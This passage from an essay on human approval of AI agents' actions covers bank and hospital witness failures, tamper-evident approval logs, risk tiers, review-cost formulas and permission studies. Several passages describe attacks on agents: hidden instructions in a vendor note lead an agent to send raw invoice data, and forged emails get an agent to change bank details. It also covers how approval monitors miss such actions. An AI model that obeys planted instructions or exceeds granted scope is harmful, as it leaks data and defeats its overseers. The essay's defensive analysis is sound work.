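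On paper, the procedure Firstpost describes required a maker, a checker and an authoriser for each SWIFT message, so no one person could send one alone. The system also generated a daily report as a further check against unauthorised transactions.

Firstpost reported, from court documents and interviews with bank executives, that in practice Shetty had passwords that let him both send and approve messages, and that a more junior official could do the same in at least some instances. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) adds that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level password without authority and shared it with people at Modi's company. If so, the borrower could approve guarantees of its own loans.

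Password sharing turns maker-checker into a formality. The software checks that two accounts took part, but it can't detect when one person is using both. The log will then show a properly approved message. A senior executive quoted by Astro Awani said staff facing a morning rush of customers "look for shortcuts" and do each other's work.

Shetty allegedly left the guarantees out of the bank's internal software, which had no link to SWIFT, so the messages appeared only in the SWIFT records. Anyone who compared the two sets of records daily would have found the first missing guarantee within a day. An official at India's central bank told Onmanorama that the fraud went on for six years without auditors or the central bank's own inspection detecting it. Police also arrested two internal auditors who sat with Shetty at the branch.

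The bank's own investigation later produced a 162-page report that counted more than 1,200 guarantees and found many more officials negligent or complicit, according to Business Insider India. It also found failures in the headquarters units responsible for credit review and international banking. Managers had discussed the bank's security weaknesses in June 2016, after hackers stole from Bangladesh's central bank, but ThePrint reports that a government inquiry found they did little about them. Shetty admitted issuing guarantees to Modi from 2010 but denied profiting from them, according to the International Chamber of Commerce.

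The case is much better evidence that a password doesn't identify a witness than that maker-checker fails to deter fraud, because many of these messages may have had no separate checker. A passkey on the controller's own phone is harder to lend, though a controller can still hand over the phone and its PIN. Compulsory leave would also have helped. Shetty stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017, despite the bank's normal practice of rotating staff, and a replacement might have asked about guarantees that weren't recorded in any ledger.

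### Witness signatures for drugs nobody saw

Hospitals have a similar problem with the witnessed disposal of leftover drugs. The second signature is meant to deter diversion, the theft of drugs by staff, but it does little if the witness signs without looking.

*Time and Motion Analysis of Controlled Substance Disposals* (Cu, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) reports on 55 disposals observed at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco. In 23 of them (42%), the person holding the drug showed the witness both the label on the syringe and the amount in it. In 21 (38%), they showed the witness neither. The person holding the drug, rather than the witness, entered the details in the dispensing cabinet 80% of the time.

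None of the 55 disposals led to a discrepancy in the records. An auditor relying on those records could not have told in which disposals the witness saw the drug. Staff also overestimated how often their colleagues read the label. The median estimate in a survey was 78% of the time.

The study is small and covers one hospital, and some witnesses may have read a label without being shown it. Three of its authors have financial interests in sensor or computer-vision technology, which could bias them against human witnesses. But the staff knew that researchers were watching, so they may be less careful on an ordinary day.

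Even a witness who watches closely can be fooled, because a thief can keep the morphine and squirt saline down the drain instead. *Controlled Substance Waste* (Breve, LeQuang and Batastini, 2022) cites an analysis of four hospitals that identified 24 points where staff could divert drugs, including forged signatures, disposals without a witness, and disposals that staff recorded but never carried out.

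Patterns across many records can expose a thief whom individual witnesses miss. An audit of the dispensing system at a Wisconsin hospital showed that one nurse had far more fentanyl overrides and disposals than other employees, according to *Nurse pleads guilty to replacing vials with saline* in Becker's Hospital Review. An override lets staff take a drug from the cabinet without the usual check.

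Records do little to deter fraud if staff learn that nobody reads them. At Mid-Valley Hospital in Washington State, a nurse stole hydromorphone, a strong opioid, from late 2021 until October 2023 by keeping leftover doses and entering overrides to get more. Pharmacy technicians regularly printed reports of the overrides, but the pharmacy director routinely filed them unread, as the hospital admitted in a settlement described in DEA's *Hospital in Washington Agrees to Pay $15,000 Penalty and Implement Corrective Actions* (2024).

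Regulators have started to demand evidence that doesn't depend on either signature. In July 2026, a West Virginia hospital system agreed to pay about $4.2 million over alleged record-keeping and reporting failures, according to DEA's *United States Reaches $4.17 Million Civil Settlement and Three-Year Compliance Agreement* (2026). The system must also spend $2.5 million on at least 750 cameras and keep the recordings for three months, or for two years if they cover an identified theft, according to Houck's *One Noncompliant Healthcare System Is Remediating its Controlled Substance Deficiencies* (2026). It must teach staff about the discipline for falsifying a witnessed disposal. Cameras can show whether the witness was in the room, although they can't distinguish morphine from saline either.

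### What an approval record must hold

The records in Mumbai and San Francisco looked complete because they showed who had approved something and left out what that person had seen or done. A useful record of the hospital's $240,000 payment would contain the following.

| Item | Example | Dispute it helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Payee, full account number, amount, invoice, and the clerk who instructed the agent | Did the controller approve this payment or a different one? |
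| Information shown | A copy of the screen, including "account added eleven minutes ago" | Did the controller ignore a warning or never receive it? |
| Identity | The controller's name, the device key, and the fingerprint or PIN check | Could a colleague have used the controller's account? |
| Time | Screen opened at 10:02, approval signed at 10:19 | Was there time to telephone the supplier? |
| Policy version | A hash of the rules in force, and the rule that required approval | Did someone change the limits beforehand? |
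| Outcome | Approved or refused, the reason, and the bank's confirmation | Did the payment system do what the controller decided? |

The payment system should write these entries itself, as the events happen. If the agent supplies them afterwards, a deceived agent will record the same false account it gave the controller. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that policymakers should stop relying on agents' explanations of their own behaviour and accept only records that the surrounding infrastructure captured at the time. The hospital can still keep the agent's explanation, labelled as such, because it may help an investigator work out how the forged email succeeded.

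Refusals belong in the log too, so that an auditor can spot a controller who approves everything.

The approver must not be able to alter the log. The simplest protection is to store it on a system where the controller has no account. The hospital can also chain the entries together with hashes, so that a later change becomes visible. If eₙ is the nth entry and hₙ is its hash, then

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ followed by eₙ)

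Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an entry from March changes every hash since March. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. The system can make this detectable by sending the latest hash to the hospital's outside auditor every evening, because the recalculated hashes wouldn't match the auditor's copies. The administrator could still alter today's entries before the evening, so the hospital may want to send the hash every few minutes.

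Even a perfect log has no entry for a payment that bypasses the gate, much as Punjab National Bank's internal software had no entry for the guarantees. Someone outside the payments team should match the bank statement against the approvals every day, so that a payment without an approval shows up the next morning.

### The moral crumple zone

A good record shows who approved a payment. Critics worry that this person will take the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented.

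Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gave that name to situations in which the nearest human operator takes responsibility for a system over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so they had to rely on a misleading inference from another tank. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe involved in the accident. News reports still focused on human error.

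Elish saw the same pattern after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. But the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at a phone, so she may have been partly to blame. Elish argues that people blamed the driver much faster than they blamed those who had designed her job, which was to watch a car that rarely needed her and take over in an emergency.

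These cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. Elish chose them to explain the idea, and she was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability. In a counterexample she gives, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame fell on its manufacturer instead of the technicians who operated it. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault after months of work.

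An approval gate could easily create a moral crumple zone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a loan-servicing agent that wrongly freezes customers' accounts after a reviewer approves the freezes. The reviewer handled 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. According to the book, the organisation remains legally accountable under European and Indian data protection law regardless of what the reviewer approved, and the approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. The book argues that correcting the agent's reasoning at the stage where the error entered is a better remedy than expecting a person to catch it at the end.

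Under that answer, the reviewer does not take on the organisation's legal duties, but their employer can still dismiss them. The answer also leaves open whether anyone should be personally accountable for an approval. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* would place responsibility on the people who configure an agent's operating limits. In the case of the forged invoice, that might be the manager who let one agent both change bank details and prepare payments.

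### Authority, time and information

Defenders of human approval can accept most of this criticism and still want a witness. On many accounts of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and understood enough about the situation. An organisation can try to meet both conditions before asking anyone to sign.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much having a real choice matters to human overseers. Their 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times, and had a few seconds each time to choose a response. The screen showed six actions, but software made only some of them available in three of the groups: four, two or one. A fourth group could use all six. Participants could also reject every action. In the last round, every available action led to a crash.

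People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and felt they had known less and done less to cause it. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejection did nothing to save the drone.

The study measured how responsible people felt in a simulation with nothing at stake, so it doesn't show who deserves blame. But the group with one option resembles a controller who can click "approve" or leave a surgical supplier unpaid. A "refuse" button wouldn't give the controller a meaningful choice if refusing only led to an angry call from the finance director. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. They also found that the one-option group made the most accurate decisions, because the software offered them only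 the right answer in the first nine rounds. When software is that reliable, adding a person with no real choice gives the organisation someone to blame but doesn't make the outcome safer.

The hospital's controller would have the authority to hold a payment for a day without anyone's permission, and to send it back with questions. The finance director could release a held payment only under their own name, with the controller's objection attached. For information, the controller would have the account's history and a telephone number from the hospital's files on the same screen as the request.

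Time is the easiest condition to measure. At fifteen minutes a check, a controller who does nothing else can complete 32 checks in an eight-hour day. The gate could stop assigning requests to that controller after the 32nd and hold the rest for someone else. A checkbox labelled "I had enough time to review this" would be a poor substitute, since a hurried controller will tick it along with everything else.

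These conditions make approval more expensive, and an employer under pressure will be tempted to drop them while keeping the signature. The approval record can make that harder to hide by showing how many requests the controller received that day, how long each one stayed open and what the screen displayed. If the finance director raises the limit from 32 to 300 to clear a backlog, the log should show the director's name next to that change.

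## Whether written rules can pick out the actions that need a witness

A controller who can check 32 payments a day usually relies on a written rule to select them. The hospital's policy sends changes of bank details and larger payments to a person, and lets the agent handle the rest. This works only if whoever wrote the rule could tell in advance which actions would be dangerous. That seems feasible for single actions where the possible loss is known, but it is much harder when actions that are harmless individually are dangerous in combination.

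### Undoing the action, and four other questions

Published schemes for sorting agents' actions use different terms but similar criteria: whether anyone can undo the action, how large a loss it could cause, whether it exposes sensitive data, whether it affects people outside the organisation, and how much else the agent can reach with the same permissions.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because when staff can undo an error, the only loss is the effort of undoing it. Another criterion is whether an adversary can influence the information behind an action. The change of bank details is vulnerable to such influence because anyone can send the hospital an email.

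A rule that classes a write as harmless because it can be reversed can miss the harm that follows, though. Staff can restore the old account number in seconds, but the $240,000 sent out in the meantime may be gone for good. It is safer to judge a write by the worst outcome it makes possible. Similarly, opening a patient's file changes no data, but it can lead to a leak that nobody can undo.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) sorts agents by how many steps they take between human checks, whether staff can reverse the results, and how far a failure could reach. An agent that makes irreversible payments to outsiders with little review belongs in a different tier from one that drafts memos, even if both run on the same model.

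AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers. The hospital examples in this table are illustrations.

| Tier | Actions | Human role | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | None at the time | Match an invoice to an order |
| Notify | Medium-risk | Someone learns of the action as it goes ahead | Change a supplier's delivery address |
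| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | A person must approve first | Change bank details; pay $240,000 |

The person in the middle tier is a monitor, so the hospital should put an action there only if someone could still stop or reverse it after the notification arrives.

AWS's security guidance is stricter about small changes and calls for one reviewer even on low-risk writes. A hospital that adopts AWS's guidance still has to decide how to classify many of its actions.

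AWS also warns against using a language model to classify requests by risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because hostile text could cause it to label a request low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final classification. They can combine the type of action with signals such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies.

### When a review is worth its cost

Tiers rank actions but don't settle where to draw the line between them. For actions with a price, an expected-loss rule can. Require a witness when

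p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful one, L is the loss if it goes through, and c is the cost of the review plus the delay.

Suppose a review takes $10 of the controller's time and the delay costs another $5, so the total cost c is $15. If one payment in 1,000 is bad and the controller catches half of the bad ones, reviewing the $240,000 payment saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $240,000 = $120. That is more than the review costs, so the payment should wait for a witness. Reviewing a $500 refund saves an average of only 25 cents, so the refund should go straight through. At these rates, a review breaks even on a payment of $30,000.

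The answer depends heavily on d:

| Chance the reviewer stops a bad payment (d) | Average saving on $240,000 | Smallest payment worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 | $300,000 |
| 13.6% | $33 | about $110,000 |
| 50% | $120 | $30,000 |
| 66.3% | $159 | about $22,600 |
| 90% | $216 | about $16,700 |

The 13.6% is the testers' overall catch rate in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, and 5% is roughly their rate late in a long session. The 66.3% comes from nurses checking alone in the 2026 trial. A controller with a 5% catch rate wouldn't be worth $15 even on the $240,000 payment.

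The number of requests also affects d. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including those that ran without review. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the exact optimum is not a reliable guide. But a hospital that lowers its threshold to catch more fraud should check whether its controllers' catch rate falls as their workload grows.

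Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If a figure is correct with probability q, and a reviewed figure is still wrong with probability r, review has the lower expected cost when

q < 1 − r − c/L

Setting p = 1 − q and r = p(1 − d) turns this into the rule above. Lonkar's version also covers a reviewer who adds errors, for instance by "correcting" an account number that was right. If r is higher than p, the review does harm even if it costs nothing. The rule is theoretical, and Lonkar notes that in practice it may need to allow for queues and differences in reviewers' skill.

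#### Estimating p and L

A clean record is weaker evidence about p than it looks. By Lonkar's calculation, the hospital would need 2,995 payments without an error to be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. It would need more if many of the invoices came from the same few suppliers, because those payments tend to be right or wrong together.

If payments under $30,000 go through without a witness, thieves will also tend to forge invoices for $29,000, and p just below the limit will be higher than the average for all payments. If p there is 1%, the break-even amount falls to $3,000. The hospital can use a different p for each kind of payment. If one in 50 payments to recently changed accounts is bad, any such payment above $1,500 is worth checking.

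The rule can still handle the change of bank details, which has no dollar amount, because L is everything the hospital would pay into the new account before anyone noticed. If the surgical supplier receives $240,000 a month and would complain after two months, L is $480,000.

Errors that spread are a reason to review more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes affect its later actions. When the expected harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, simply comparing the two would mean reviewing nothing, but in the model it is worth reviewing about a fifth of actions. When the harm is 80% of the cost, it is worth reviewing nearly all of them. The model assumes that review removes all the harm, so it probably overstates how much review is worthwhile.

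*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of multiplying probability by consequence in a simulation of 2.4 million actions, grouped into tasks of 20. It compared gates that used the same amount of computing on checks but checked different actions. Serious errors occurred in 14.75% of tasks when the gate checked the actions most likely to fail, and in 5.82% when it ranked actions by the chance of failure multiplied by the consequence. Ranking by consequence alone reduced this to 4.38%, although total harm was somewhat higher and more actions went to a person. This is encouraging for people who write rules, since they usually know more about how much harm an action could do than about how likely it is to be wrong.

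The absolute numbers are much less reliable. The simulation assumed that human approval removes 96% of failures, far above the catch rates in the studies of nurses and testers. When the team halved the effectiveness of every kind of check, the serious-error rate of its preferred method rose from 7% to 21%.

An average is also the wrong guide when the organisation couldn't survive the loss. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that if a harm is irreversible and larger than a firm can tolerate, the firm has to prevent it outright. It can deny the agent permission, or send the action through a separate route with its own authorisation. For patient records, where L could be an injury, the hospital will probably have to assign tiers by clinical judgement, because any dollar figure would be largely invented.

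### Yan's test of user-written rules

All of this assumes that people can and will write rules that settle decisions. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the participants' assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

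One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an automated reviewer had already allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

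| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided every case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but did not reliably save time. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

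The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 "never" and 10 "allow". Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no useful ones, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

Yan can't explain why this group approved so much more when asked. Writing rules may have reassured people that the dangerous cases were under control, but the experiment didn't test that. Some people may also have wanted what they approved. A traveller who accepts $12 of insurance has gone beyond the assigned task but hasn't necessarily made a mistake. No real money was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the original groups gave a similar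 result.

The experiment is good evidence that offering people an "ask" option doesn't by itself make an agent safer. It is much weaker evidence against rules that settle decisions, because participants wrote few such rules.

#### Labelling tools automatically

Rules about "spending" or "deleting" also need a way to identify which tools spend or delete. Yan had a language model label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and compared the results with labels from three people. On 100 previously unseen tools, the model correctly labelled the main action for 90%, the complete set of actions for 69%, data sensitivity for 78% and effects on outsiders for 87%.

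In a simulated test, a "never" rule based on these labels missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Half of the ten hardest tools received different action labels on different runs. Yan deliberately chose many difficult tools, so results should be better on ordinary ones. Even so, Yan considers the labeller too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself. The hospital's payment agent might have 20 functions, which staff could label by hand in an afternoon.

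### Whether experts would write better rules

A finance department has three advantages over Yan's participants. It can write rules about amounts, payees and the age of an account, instead of one rule for all spending. It can test those rules on years of past payments. And the person who writes the rules doesn't have to be the person who answers the requests.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and stresses that the right permissions depend on the user and the context. In its example, a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines would block a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, yet allow too much for one who never wants to share a passport. A hospital can set one policy on supplier payments for everyone, so it doesn't have to suit each clerk's preferences.

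Experts may still disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Some of this disagreement came from the temperaments Turan assigned, so real finance staff might agree more.

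Yan's three human labellers, who had to identify what each tool does, scored 0.88 on a similar scale. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the common-sense view that people agree more easily on whether an action changes an account number than on whether it is risky. The hospital should therefore write "every change of bank details waits for a witness" instead of "risky changes wait for a witness", and debate which changes are risky while drafting the rule.

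None of these studies compared expert-written rules with case-by-case approval in a real accounts department. Expert rules would very likely do better than four broad categories chosen by people in an 11-minute session, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Twenty-four payments of $10,000

Even a well-chosen threshold fails if someone can split the action. A thief who wants $240,000 can send 24 invoices for $10,000 each. The expected-loss rule lets all 24 through because reviewing each one costs $15 and saves only $5 on average, but it would have held a single $240,000 payment for review.

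The remedy is to apply the threshold to a running total. The hospital could add up everything it has paid to each bank account over the past 30 days and require a witness for any payment that would take the total past $30,000. The fourth $10,000 payment would then wait, and the thief would get $30,000 instead of $240,000. The hospital should total payments by account number, because a thief might attach one account to several supplier records, and it should include payments by every agent and clerk. A rolling period works better than a calendar month, which lets a thief collect up to the limit on the 31st and again on the 1st.

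Honest suppliers will sometimes exceed the limit too. A caterer that sends a $10,000 invoice every week would need a witness for the fourth invoice, so the hospital may want higher limits for suppliers with a long and steady history. A thief with ten accounts could still take $300,000, which is a reason to also limit combined payments to all new accounts.

Zhang and colleagues found that one kind of cumulative limit did worse than none. They gave each task a budget for total risk, and once the agent had used it up, the system escalated every later action. With the same amount of computing, serious errors affected 11.82% of tasks with the budget and 7.02% without it, because the system used its checks on harmless actions late in the task. Their simulation did not include a thief splitting payments to stay under a limit. The hospital can reasonably use a running total to cap what one account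 receives and still judge each action on its own risk.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Running totals work for money because amounts add up, but other combinations of actions are harder to describe in a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

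In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests like this, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt that described only the next action, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. With a fourth screen that linked the relevant steps in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, volunteers approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

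About three-quarters of the improvement came from showing people the exact details, the original instruction and the log. The benefit of linking the steps was uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 points and a 95% interval that included zero. When the danger passed through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the plain log and the same number with the linked history. The median decision took 33 seconds with the linked history, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

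Software can apply a written rule to the same history. The team built a monitor that tracks which files came from which sources and compares each proposed action with the user's restriction. It detected 107 of 120 violations. It caught 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% when the team removed its memory of those steps. When the monitor was used as a gate on two small open models, the number of harmful actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 attacks on each. It also blocked a few legitimate tasks. With incomplete records, it caught only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, so the hospital would have to keep logs from every system the agent uses.

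*Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, uses rules that depend on what the agent has already done and seen. If a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", a list of permitted tools would let it send any amount to anyone. A history-dependent rule makes the agent look up last week's transactions first, then lets it send money only to a sender, and in an amount, that appear there. A similar rule for the hospital would allow payment only to an account that was on file before the invoice arrived.

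These rules catch only the combinations that somebody thought to describe. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) at least prompts people to look for them. Its scoring sheet for new agents includes "aggregation risk", meaning harm that accumulates, and gives the worst score to agents that combine or infer information across sessions.

### Approvals that outlive their context

An "always allow" button usually saves a much broader rule than the user had in mind. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe a user who lets an agent search files for pricing data and, tired of the prompts, selects "always allow". Later the agent uses the same search tool on the user's entire home directory and emails what it finds to an outsider. The software doesn't ask again because it recorded permission to use the tool without limiting it to a folder.

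Conleash reuses an approval only within stated limits and offers narrower choices, such as this file only or this folder only. The limits cover where the data comes from, where it may go, how sensitive it is and what the tool may do to it. In recordings of 50 real agent sessions, Conleash caught 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a limit. In a study with 16 people, participants chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when these were limited in scope, and 15 preferred the system. The study was small, and people can like a permission that is still the wrong one, but the result suggests that people will accept narrower permissions if the software makes them easy to choose.

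AWS allows reusable approvals for routine operations under similar conditions. Each approval should cover a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, and the organisation should be able to audit and revoke it. High-risk operations should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. AWS advises against approving all future operations of one type. The hospital might let a controller approve three months of the caterer's weekly invoices in advance, provided each is for no more than $10,000 and is paid to the existing account, but it shouldn't allow reusable approvals for changes of bank details.

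An approval can become out of date before it expires. *Anumati* (2026), a design for recording agents' consent to a service's rules, requires fresh consent when the rules change, when the agent's capabilities change, or when a different person becomes responsible for the agent. The same triggers make sense for human approvals. If the hospital moves its agent to a new model on Tuesday, the three-month approval the controller gave on Monday is based on experience with software that is no longer running.

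Sources disagree somewhat about whether a good record should earn an agent more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as consent to future actions. Both can be right if the evidence of reliability comes from audited results instead of past approvals. For the hospital, a hundred payments that match the suppliers' own statements would be some evidence that the agent is reliable, even though it would need 2,995 to show that p is below 0.1%.

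### Approving the whole plan

When actions are dangerous in combination, the controller can review them together before any of them starts. The agent would submit a plan, such as paying 40 listed invoices, totaling $310,000, to the accounts on file. The controller would approve the list once, and the gate would then check each payment against it. Any payment that isn't on the list, or differs in payee, account or amount, would go back to the controller. Splitting a payment wouldn't help a thief, because the controller would see all the pieces and their total on one screen.

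Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes in multi-step tasks. The study compared a single check at the end with intermediate checks at points calculated with a mathematical model. The intermediate checks cut average task time by 13.5%, because people found errors before the agent had built more work on them, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. In these tasks, people could correct an error and redo the steps. The hospital can't take back a payment to a thief, so it must have a check before the money leaves, wherever the model would place the others.

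A plan also needs protection from whatever the agent reads while writing it. If the agent opens the forged email first, the thief's account number may be on the list the controller approves. *Sapien* avoids this by deriving the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. From "pay this week's invoices", it could allow payments only to accounts already on file. The email might still lead the agent to propose new bank details, but the change would fall outside the plan, so the controller would have to approve it separately.

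## How much approval slows work, and what people do when they cannot wait

When the agent proposes new bank details that aren't in the approved plan, the change waits until the controller can review it. The wait depends more on how busy the controller is than on how long the check takes.

Suppose a reviewer clears 12 requests an hour on average, or one every five minutes. If μ is the number the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the number that arrive, the mean time from request to decision, in hours, is

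W = 1 / (μ − λ)

The mean time is 10 minutes with 6 arrivals an hour, 30 minutes with 10, and an hour with 11. At 12 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing.

The formula describes one reviewer who takes requests in order. It assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that checks vary randomly in length, and that conditions stay the same long enough for an average to settle. Clerks who send requests as they finish separate pieces of work roughly fit these assumptions. An agent doesn't, because it may read the morning's invoices and submit six requests in the same second. The sixth then waits for the other five, even if the reviewer was idle. If requests always arrive in bursts of b, the mean time rises by a factor of (b + 1)/2.

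| Requests per hour | One reviewer, single requests | One reviewer, bursts of six | Two reviewers sharing a queue, single requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 35 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 11 | 1 hour | 3 hours 30 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 12 | keeps growing | keeps growing | 6.7 minutes |

When an approver is near capacity, one extra request delays everyone behind it. If arrivals rise from 10 to 11 an hour, the new request takes an hour and each of the other ten takes half an hour longer, which adds six hours of waiting. The expected-loss rule for choosing which payments to review assumed that delay costs $5 per payment. That is reasonable for a controller with time to spare but much too low for an overloaded one.

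The hospital's controller can clear 32 requests in an eight-hour day, so a gate that sends 32 leaves no spare capacity. The mean time to a decision is two hours at 28 requests a day and one hour at 24.

### Change boards in DORA's surveys

Much of the evidence on approval delays in software comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google Cloud. DORA surveys people who build and run software about how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes fail. It then sorts teams into four groups, from low to elite performers.

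DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) compared light and heavy approval processes. In a heavy process, significant changes need approval from a senior manager or an outside body such as a change advisory board, a committee that reviews proposed changes. Respondents with heavy processes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that these processes were associated with fewer failed changes. A possible explanation, which the data supported, is that extra approvals slow releases, so teams save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

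Some of the delay may come from confusion about the process. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

These findings do not prove that change boards cause poor performance. DORA surveyed people at one point in time and recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. An approval step also lengthens the time to release almost by definition, and that time helps determine who counts as a low performer, so part of the 2.6 comes from how performance was measured. Poor performance may also lead companies to create boards. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* notes that companies sometimes set one up after a series of failed releases. If those boards brought an unusually high failure rate down to the average, a survey would show no benefit.

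DORA's 2019 report is also slightly inconsistent about its earlier findings. It says in one sentence that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in previous research, which would mean fewer failures. This is probably an error, because the next paragraph says earlier research found no such benefit. Octopus Deploy quotes *Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, as finding no correlation.

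#### What an auditor can answer

An auditor can reply that DORA measured the wrong outcome. Suppose a programmer at the hospital adds a line that sends one payment a month to the programmer's own account. The change installs quickly and never crashes, so it scores well on DORA's four measures. Separation of duties exists partly to prevent such changes, and failure rates don't measure whether it succeeds. Auditors also need evidence that someone authorised each change, which a board's minutes provide.

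The reply is sound, but it supports having a second person more than it supports having a board. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review by Britain's FCA, which found that change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. In some firms, the board rejected no changes in 2019. An auditor can't rely much on approval from a board that never rejects anything, though a high approval rate can mean that the proposals were good, as with permission prompts.

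Forrester's *The New Change Management* partly supports the case for formal processes. In its research, effective change management was strongly correlated with system availability, but sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not correlated with availability or the failure rate.

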